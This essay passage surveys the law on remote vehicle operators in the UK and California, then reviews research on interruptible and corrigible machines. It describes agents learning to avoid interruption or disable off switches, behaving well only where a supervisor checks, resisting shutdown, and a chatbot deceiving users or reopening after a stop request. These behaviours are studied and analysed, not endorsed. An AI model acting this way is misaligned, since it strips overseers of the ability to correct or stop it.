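Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment, and not an individual, controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A journey would therefore not count as autonomous if a remote worker watched constantly, ready to take the controls, even if the worker never touched them.

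This condition separates jobs that look alike. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. If so, their monitoring is probably not the kind the Act describes. A safety operator's would be, if the operator kept a finger on a stop button, even if weeks passed without a reason to press it. Under the British definition, a watcher who is ready to step in changes the legal status of the journey, whereas Frankfurt's watcher, who never intervenes, leaves Jones responsible for his action.

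The Act provides for a licensed operator on trips without a responsible person on board. This company must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems on the journey. A separate company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Neither company is a driver in the ordinary sense. If someone on board has to be available to take over, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

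If a remote person takes control of the vehicle's movement, the vehicle is no longer travelling autonomously, and that person's duties probably fall under the ordinary law on drivers. The Act does not fully regulate remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended that the government ban remote driving from abroad, because the police could do little about a dangerous driver in another country. Advice from abroad is less of a problem, since the vehicle can reject it.

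In 2025 the government was planning to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

### California: whoever switches the system on

In 2012, before driverless taxis were in service, California's Vehicle Code defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. "Person" in the Code includes companies, so the operator of a robotaxi is probably the company that puts the car into service, rather than a remote agent who answers a question during the trip.

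The state's Department of Motor Vehicles defined "remote operator" in its 2018 rules for testing cars with no driver inside. A remote operator is a licensed person who is not in the driver's seat, engages and monitors the vehicle, and can talk to anyone on board. The operator may also be able to drive the car, but this isn't required. The term therefore covered both remote driving and remote assistance, which SAE treats as separate jobs. In 2025 the department proposed new rules that deal with remote drivers and remote assistants separately.

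A different California law, AB 1777, deals with what went wrong in the blackout. The legislature passed it in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when the car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires a telephone line for emergency services. According to KQED, someone has to answer within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes one city employee spent on hold.

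Emergency officials can also send the manufacturer an electronic message that marks an area on the map. Within two minutes, the manufacturer has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official doesn't command the cars directly, and each car's software still has to find its own way out. The order restricts where every car in the fleet can drive, much as a keep-out zone does for the rover on Mars.

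The company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave, but the cars can take longer to go. A car boxed in by traffic, or one whose software is waiting for an answer, could receive the order and stay where it is. If nobody at the company can steer it, a firefighter may still have to get in and drive it.

A remote takeover like Tesla's fits the 2012 definition poorly. During one, a person in an office is steering, the driver's seat is empty, and the person who caused the autonomous technology to engage may be someone else or the company itself. German law and SAE would both call the person at the controls the driver. A takeover at 10 miles per hour in Austin, where Tesla runs the service, involves the same physical act, but neither the German ordinance nor the Californian code applies there.

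## What does a learning machine learn from being overridden?

The override of the Waymo car in Austin ended when the police officer got out. But if a machine learns from experience, an override can change its behaviour long afterwards, because its record of what it did and what followed includes a person's actions.

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It has to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Many of these learners keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*x*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *x*. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the action just taken slightly to reflect the result. They usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes try another at random in case it is better.

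An interruption distorts how a machine learns from reward, because the reward that follows depends partly on what the person did. A machine that gets less reward whenever people interrupt it may learn to avoid the places where they do so, or to disable the stop button. If interruptions increase its reward, it may learn to provoke them.

### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Its designers want it to go outside because they consider that job more important. But half the time it rains, and a person then shuts the robot down and brings it back inside, so it earns nothing.

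Whether it goes out depends on how it updates its estimates. Two common algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, share the rule

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − η) *Q*(*x*, *a*) + η × target,

where η is a small learning rate. They differ in the target. If *r* is the reward and *x*′ the next situation, then

Sarsa: target = *r* + *Q*(*x*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the machine actually takes next

Q-learning: target = *r* + the largest *Q*(*x*′, *b*) for any action *b*.

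(Both normally multiply the later value by a discount factor below 1, which this example leaves out.)

Suppose the robot has already learned that, once it is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back in empty-handed is worth 0. Stepping out pays nothing in itself. Both versions of the robot start by rating it at 1, and η is 0.1. Then it rains, and a person makes the robot go back in. The new ratings for stepping out are

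Sarsa: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

Q-learning: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.

Over many trips, Sarsa's rating for stepping out settles around (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays inside. Q-learning still rates stepping out at 1, so the Q-learning robot goes out however often people bring it back. With these rewards, the Sarsa robot would stay inside whenever people interrupted more than 40 per cent of its trips.

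Both ratings are calculated correctly. Stepping out earns 0.5 on average while the interruptions continue, and it would earn 1 if they stopped.

Q-learning gives the answer the designers want only because they treat the interruption as a change in the robot's *action*. Orseau and Armstrong model it as a temporary policy that someone imposes on the machine. If the designers instead treated the shutdown as something that happens to the robot while it carries boxes, like a gust of wind, carrying would be worth only 0.5, and Q-learning too would keep the robot inside.

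### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning what would be best without them. Let *V*\*(*t*) be the most reward that any policy could earn from time *t* onwards if nobody interrupted the machine again, and let *V*(*t*) be what the learner's own policy would earn under the same assumption. The strong version of the definition requires that

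*V*\*(*t*) − *V*(*t*) → 0 as *t* increases,

whatever rule people use to decide when to interrupt, and whatever they make the machine do.

Q-learning meets this definition, but Sarsa needs a small change to meet it. When someone interrupts the machine, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the machine's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed. On a rainy day, the warehouse robot would update its estimate as if it had gone on to carry the box. The general idea, as Yudkowsky (2017) paraphrases it in *Interruptibility*, is that after an interruption the machine should update as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

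The proofs require a finite number of situations and actions, and the machine must be able to get from any situation to any other. It must also keep trying every action in every situation. If a person sent the robot back in every time it stepped out, it would never learn the reward for carrying boxes.

For that reason, the proofs allow the stop button to fail at first. Once someone has pressed it, the machine responds with a probability θ that rises towards 1. One permitted schedule is

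θ = 1 − *c*/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of times the machine has been in that situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button fails one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable, but the machine explores more slowly.

These conditions fit a robot that gets wet better than one that might fall down a staircase, because a wrecked robot can't return to its earlier situations and nobody would accept a button that sometimes fails at the top of the stairs. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised learner in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Mistakes in that setting may be permanent, but no computer could run the learner.

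The definition also assumes that the designers have chosen the right rewards and that interruptions contain no further information about the task. Suppose rain ruins the boxes, but nobody included this in the reward. The person who brings the robot in knows this, but a safely interruptible learner is designed not to learn it from the interruption.

### Several learners on one road

A machine can also learn from other machines' interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car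 therefore learns to follow too closely, since the time it saves outweighs the penalty. Adam still controls his brakes, but if he needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely.

Making each car safely interruptible on its own does not solve the problem, because nobody ever interrupts Bob's car. When several machines learn together, there may also be no single best policy to approach. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility by how the machines learn. The machines must keep exploring, and how they update their estimates after given actions in a given situation must not depend on how often people interrupt them.

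Q-learning satisfies this definition if each machine observes what all the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions. A simple game shows why. Two machines each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Machine B currently prefers 1, but with probability ε it picks at random. Interruptions force it to choose 1 with probability θ. When machine A chooses 0, its chance of a reward is

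(ε/2) × (1 − θ).

If ε is 0.2, that is 10 per cent without interruptions and 5 per cent when θ is one half. Machine A's estimate falls because people are interrupting B, although A cannot observe the interruptions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling every machine whenever someone interrupts any of them, so that they can all discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience can introduce its own bias. The deletion is harmless in El Mhamdi's model because the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the actions, not on what would have followed. Real drivers may not behave like that. If Adam brakes because he has seen ice that the cars' sensors missed, discarding those moments makes the cars underestimate the danger of the road.

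### When a supervisor changes the action

Langlois and Everitt, whose model separates the action a policy selects from the action the machine carries out, used it to compare how different algorithms respond to overrides. They add one function to the usual description of a learning problem,

*P*(*a* | π, *x*),

the probability that the machine carries out action *a* in situation *x* when its policy is π. Without a supervisor, this is just the policy's own probability of selecting *a*. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the machine act.

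They trained four algorithms. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, should ignore the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the actions carried out, should account for later interventions but not for one that affects its present action. Evolution strategies, which search for whichever complete policy gets the most reward, should account for both. This helps answer a question Orseau and Armstrong had left open, whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Such methods adapt to overrides, at least in their plain form.

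In one test, a flawed reward function gave the machine more for exploiting an error than for completing the task. The machine chose between a simulation, where completing the task earned 0 and exploiting the error earned 1, and the real task, where these earned 2 and 3. Whenever the machine entered the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the error there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. In one round out of ten, the machine landed in the option it hadn't chosen. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

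| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real task | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

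Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well where the supervisor looked and exploiting the error in the reward elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer might prefer the two algorithms that earned the least, because their failures make the error obvious.

Two more tests, on small grids, came from earlier work by Jan Leike and others. In one, a supervisor might stop the machine on its way to a goal unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the machine could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it.

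So an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing what the machine records. If it records the move it selected rather than the random one it made, drunkenness becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The off switch can still count as a change to the action. This works only if the change depends on the machine's choice at that moment, and not on its policy as a whole.

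These results are about learning, so a secure stop button doesn't remove the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build overrides "outside the agent's reasoning loop", where an AI agent can't tamper with them. That would protect the off switch in the grid, but it would not have helped Adam, whose brakes worked, or the supervisor who checked a policy that behaved differently in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt also mention an experiment by William Saunders and others in which a learner found inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

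### Memory after an override

An override can also disturb a machine that has finished training, if its policy relies on memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that had to reach a destination among ten other aircraft. It detected the others only intermittently, so its neural network had to remember where they had been. During an override, the network kept updating this memory from a flight path it hadn't chosen.

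They flew each route twice under identical conditions, once with an override and once without. With one continuous two-second override, the drone failed on the overridden flight but succeeded on the other in 48 per cent of the pairs. With four half-second overrides, the figure was about 30 per cent. They excluded collisions during or just after an override so that the supervisor's poor steering wouldn't be counted as the network's failure.

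The drone's new position explains part of this harm. To isolate the memory's effect, Conrad and colleagues copied the interrupted drone's memory into its twin mid-flight, without changing the twin's position, and collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. Wiping the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because it also erased useful information about the other aircraft.

The best of their three redesigns reduced collisions after an override by 74 per cent without making uninterrupted flights worse. It gives the network its own last proposal and a flag that shows whether somebody else's command replaced it. El Mhamdi and colleagues' solution also relies on such a signal. In both cases, the machine copes better with overrides when it can detect them. But detecting overrides also gives a machine some of the information it would need to learn to avoid them, so the signal's safety depends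 on the algorithm that uses it.

### Takeovers as lessons

People usually have a reason for taking over, and many robot builders want their machines to learn from it. An older method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to copy recordings of a person doing the task. The policy's small errors lead the machine into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm deals with this by letting the machine act and asking an expert for the right action in the situations it reaches. But the expert has to name the right action without being fully in control, which is hard and can be dangerous in a moving car.

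Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let a human expert take full control whenever the expert judged it necessary, and trained the policy on the expert's actions. The method outperformed both behavioral cloning and the original DAgger at a driving task, in simulation and with a real car.

Recent systems apply this idea to robot arms. *Recova* (2026) reports that training on takeovers raised the average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, on tasks that included stacking rings, packing a pencil box and drawing a mahjong tile. Adding separate skills for recovering from mistakes raised it to 87.5 per cent. Although the samples were small, takeovers on the mahjong task fell from seven of eight attempts in the first round of training to none of seven in the fourth.

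In *UniIntervene* (2026), a software agent also intervenes while the robot learns. On five tasks with a real arm, average success was 8.6 per cent higher than with HIL-SERL, an earlier method that uses human corrections, and people intervened 57 per cent less. Human takeovers can fall even when the policy needs just as much help, because another program may be providing it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) therefore also measures how long each program has control, and keeps a human override as a separate safety layer.

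*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of steps that a person controlled over the last five attempts. If each attempt has 200 steps and a person controlled 50 of the 1,000 total, the share is 5 per cent. The share is a useful measure of how much work people still do, but a machine can also lower it by avoiding the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor pressed an emergency stop if the lander descended too fast near the ground. A method called RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground. This lander had the same fault as the Sarsa robot that stayed in the warehouse, except that here the designers had made avoiding interventions the goal.

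The paper's own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy that already has some useful information about the task. It penalises the machine for each stop and for departing from that policy. With RIFT, the lander learned to land. RLIF worked well only when the supervisor stopped the machine at almost any mistake.

Copying the person's actions has a different weakness. Pronovost and colleagues point out that HG-DAgger uses what the expert did after taking over, but not their choice of when to take over. A car trained this way might learn to steer back from the kerb without learning not to drift towards it.

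People's corrections are also often poor. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as lessons of mixed quality because steering a whole humanoid remotely is difficult. *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to people's corrections in the parts of a movement where those corrections agree, and gives it more room to find its own solution where they vary.

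### Is a learned correction the machine's own decision?

Suppose a person repeatedly takes over a robot arm to make it pick up a cup by the handle rather than the rim. After training, the arm picks it up by the handle on its own. The movement is then internally determined, since it depends on the arm's policy and not on an outside signal, and in this limited sense the correction has become the machine's own decision.

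This doesn't show how much the machine contributes to the choice. If the cup is always in the same place, a policy that copies the person may do little more than replay a recording, and the trainer controls the arm in advance, much as a programmer controls a machine on a fixed test track. Turning the cup so that its handle is against a wall would test this. If the arm still reaches for the handle, it has learned a movement, but if it takes the rim instead, it is also responding to where the cup is, though its trainers could have taught it to do that.

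The type of override matters too, because a takeover shows the machine what to do, while a stop only shows it what not to do. In some of their simulations, Pronovost and colleagues placed the stops to rule out part of what a simulated expert would have done. RIFT found ways to complete the task that neither the expert nor the earlier policy had used, so the supervisor had narrowed the machine's options without supplying the solution. Even takeovers needn't determine the result, since the final policies in *Q-OIL* often differed from what people had done when they took over.

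The warehouse robot passes McCarthy's test for simple free will in a minimal way, because it compares two ratings before choosing one. A network that only copies movements fails the test, even if it picks up every cup correctly.

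## Why would a machine with its own goals accept a stop signal?

People had to interrupt the warehouse robot many times before its ratings changed, but a machine that plans ahead can predict how a stop would affect its goal before anyone has ever stopped it. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring someone a cup of coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, on such a robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot's designers gave it no instinct for survival, but its planner gives a low score to any plan in which the robot is switched off, because the coffee won't arrive. If one of the available plans includes disabling the off switch, that plan may score highest.

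Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that a machine pursues because it helps with some other goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that this applies to most goals. In their example, a machine can enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices, or shut down permanently, which gives up every other outcome. Suppose a machine can end up in any of four states, one of which is being off, and each is equally likely to be the state its goal ranks highest. Then three goals out of four favour staying on. With a hundred states, 99 out of 100 do.

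In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to a related argument on the grounds that training doesn't leave all goals equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one before and could do many other things with it. A machine that has learned to honour requests may also honour them in a new situation. It may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh what it would gain by staying on. So the count shows that a stop conflicts with most conceivable goals, but not that it conflicts with the goals of the machines people actually train.

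In tests that Thorstad reviews, some language models continued a task after being told they were about to be shut down, but clearer instructions removed nearly all of this behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for testing whether AI agents halt on request. The method lets the agent verify that the request comes from an authorised operator.

### Cutting the power and requesting a stop

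Unlike a pulled plug, a shutdown request works only if the machine's software carries it out. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore uses separate variables for the machine's decision to obey and for the shutdown itself. A machine may decide to obey and still fail to shut down completely, for example because it has handed work to other programs that ignore the request.

Even where cutting the power is safe, a machine's goals matter if it can act before anyone does so. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) notes that a simple program can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it.

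### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their model has one person and one machine. The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person, and its goal is to maximise that value, but it doesn't know what *U* is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it, which yields *U*.
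- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

To put numbers on this, suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the average result is

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2.

If it waits, and the person always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10. The average result is then

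(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option. The machine has a reason to wait, even if it gives the switch no special weight, because the person's choice depends on information that the machine lacks and that matters to its goal.

For the general case, let *p*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over the machine's uncertainty. The gain from waiting is

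Δ = E[*p*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always makes the right choice. It is positive if the machine also thinks the action could be good or bad. This holds even if the machine is 99 per cent sure the action is good, although the gain is then small.

The argument wouldn't work if the machine regarded the person as a random event. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, regardless of what it was about to do, waiting would yield an average of 1, compared with 2 for acting at once. The machine would do better not to wait, and it would have a reason to protect itself against lightning.

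People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, so that she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting then yields

(0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*)) + (0.4 × −10 × *e*) = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the machine does better by ignoring her, and if she is wrong half the time, her signal is no more useful to it than the lightning.

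A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting. If it waits for a person who wrongly stops it with probability *e*, its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − *e*), so it never gains by waiting and does worse whenever *e* is above zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model, where a machine without uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible person.

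A single error rate is a simplification, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who chooses wrongly about an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|*U*| / β)),

where a larger β means a more erratic person. If β is 5, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 40 per cent of the time when it is worth only +2 or −2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine may have, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics.

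A machine that ignores its off switch isn't always faulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is very likely to misjudge when to stop.

Designers can't solve the problem simply by making machines as uncertain as possible. A machine with no idea what people value wouldn't know which action to propose, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available. The model also assumes that the machine can learn about *U* only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

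### When the machine's values contain an error

The off-switch game assumes that the machine is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows.)

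Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

2 − 52θ,

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and can advise the machine. But in one case out of ten, the machine's formula contains a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. It then rates the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, and takes it whatever the person advises.

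The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative. A stop button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because its faulty formula assigns a higher value to continuing than to stopping.

The result changes if the button works without the machine's agreement. The person can then advise the safe action and stop any machine that starts on the risky one. This yields

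(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9.

But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, a faulty machine will avoid them, and the average is negative again.

Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a machine whose goal is to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". The machine might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal.

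This objection is serious because people want a stop button mainly for when something else has gone wrong. In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to accept correction only if its designers got its beliefs and its idea of value roughly right. Carey would prefer a machine whose shutdown depends on one small module that engineers have verified.

### When the person and the machine see different things

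The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine has obtained code that works on only one of them. She knows the version but not the type of code, while the machine knows the type of code but not the version. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

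| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average result of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. So a machine with the same goal as a perfectly rational person can still have a reason not to wait for her.

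If the machine could report which code it had, the person would allow only the two good combinations, the machine would always wait, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can report everything it observes, the other can make every decision. But a channel that carries only part of the information can make the machine wait less often than it would with no channel. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can also make the machine wait less often. These results count against the idea that better-informed supervisors always make machines more willing to defer. They assume a single round and no penalty for consulting the person, so they may not hold for longer exchanges.

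### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues began from the behaviour that people want and then asked what goals would produce it. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, or at least reports the damage.
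- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it changes itself or builds other machines.

Soares and colleagues argue that designers should remove a machine's reasons to resist rather than restrain a machine that has them. Similarly, if a toaster burns the bread, its designers shouldn't add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The researchers think it unwise to build a machine that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable machine might get around restraints that their designers thought were secure.

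One proposal is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the stop button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 10 for continuing its work. If it gets 3 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it gets 15, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving.

### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, tries to make the two cases exactly equal. Let *U*ₙ be the score for the machine's normal work and *U*ₛ the score for shutting down properly. The machine maximises

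*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button, or *U*ₛ + *f* if someone does.

The adjustment *f* compensates the machine for what it loses by stopping:

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | button not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | button pressed].

In the example, a machine that earned 3 for shutting down would get an adjustment of 7. It would do its normal work, shut down on request and pay nothing to make a press more or less likely. (Safe interruptibility applies a similar idea to learning.)

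Soares and colleagues illustrate two faults in the technique, one with a coin and the other with a building site. In the coin example, the machine scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press would be 10. Compensation for a press would equal that average, so the machine's expected score would be 10 whichever way the coin landed. The arm would double the expected score without affecting the coin. In a more dangerous setting, such a machine might commit itself to doing damage after every poor result so that people would shut it down.

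On the building site, the machine writes software to control heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button, but this would take slightly longer. Until someone presses the button, the machine behaves as if nobody ever will, so it won't accept even the smallest delay to make a safe stop possible.

A variant called causal indifference handles the building site example. It scores each plan both with and without a shutdown order, and ignores any effect the plan has on the chance of that order. The machine then has a reason to prepare for a stop but none to prevent or provoke one. Carey and Everitt note that the machine still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when a stop is necessary.

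Exact indifference is also hard to use. Carey points out that if stopping and continuing always score the same, the machine's goal doesn't determine which it should do. The designer could let the person break the tie, but the machine would then defer to that person whenever it could shut down, leaving little reason to make it autonomous.

### What human control would require

Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which a person really controls whether a machine runs. Their example is a future chatbot built to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might influence whether a user requests a shutdown, and it might open a new window after she has requested one. They define three conditions:

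| Condition | What it requires | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The machine, and anything it has started, shuts down whenever the person requests it | It continues in a new window |
| Vigilance | The person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, stopping is better than continuing | It deceives her about its plans |
| Caution | Shutting the machine down never leaves her below a neutral level of well-being, on average | It makes itself indispensable |

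Carey and Everitt call a machine that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable" and prove that its expected value to the person is not negative. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person tells the machine to stop, and an obedient machine does. The result is therefore at least as good as stopping, and the machine's caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

A machine could also shut down whenever it should without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. For example, the chatbot might manipulate its user, work out from her reactions what she really wants, and then do the opposite of what she orders if that serves her better. She might be satisfied with the outcome, but if her values changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still disobey her.

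Carey and Everitt compare this with non-obstruction, which means that letting the machine run remains at least as good as having it off, even if the person changes her mind. They prove that a machine is non-obstructive exactly when it meets the obedience and vigilance conditions, as long as her change of mind doesn't make her less vigilant. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction.

These definitions are clearer than the original list for corrigibility, and easier to test because they concern behaviour rather than intentions. They still permit some manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power, if the overall result was good. Checking for vigilance and caution also requires knowing what the person values. If designers could specify that completely, they could build a machine to pursue it directly and would have much less need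 for a stop button.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approaches the problem through a machine's preferences, meaning how it ranks outcomes. His machine can leave its stop button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. As Thorstad sets it out, Thornley's first theorem assumes, among other things, that the machine's rankings are consistent, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Such a machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

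A machine with no preference between stopping and continuing would have no such reason to prevent a stop signal or to cause one. Exact indifference would be enough, but any small improvement to one option would create a preference. Thornley's *The shutdown problem*, which discusses incomplete preferences as a solution, distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap". Someone choosing between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may have no preference, and may still have none after a five-pound discount on one of them. If she had been exactly indifferent, the discount would have decided her choice. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete, since they neither rank the two options nor treat them as equal.

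Thornley proposes that a machine should have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two in five steps, but have no preference between any two-step outcome and any five-step one. It should then choose between lengths at random rather than try to keep running.

In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simulated machines to behave in this way, as Thorstad reports. The machines moved around small grids to collect coins, and could press a button that extended the game. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when every available length is equally likely:

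neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), summed over the possible lengths *l*.

With two possible game lengths, a machine that picks each half the time scores 1, and a machine that always picks the same one scores 0. The second measure, usefulness, is the number of coins the machine collected divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained machines came close to the maximum on both measures.

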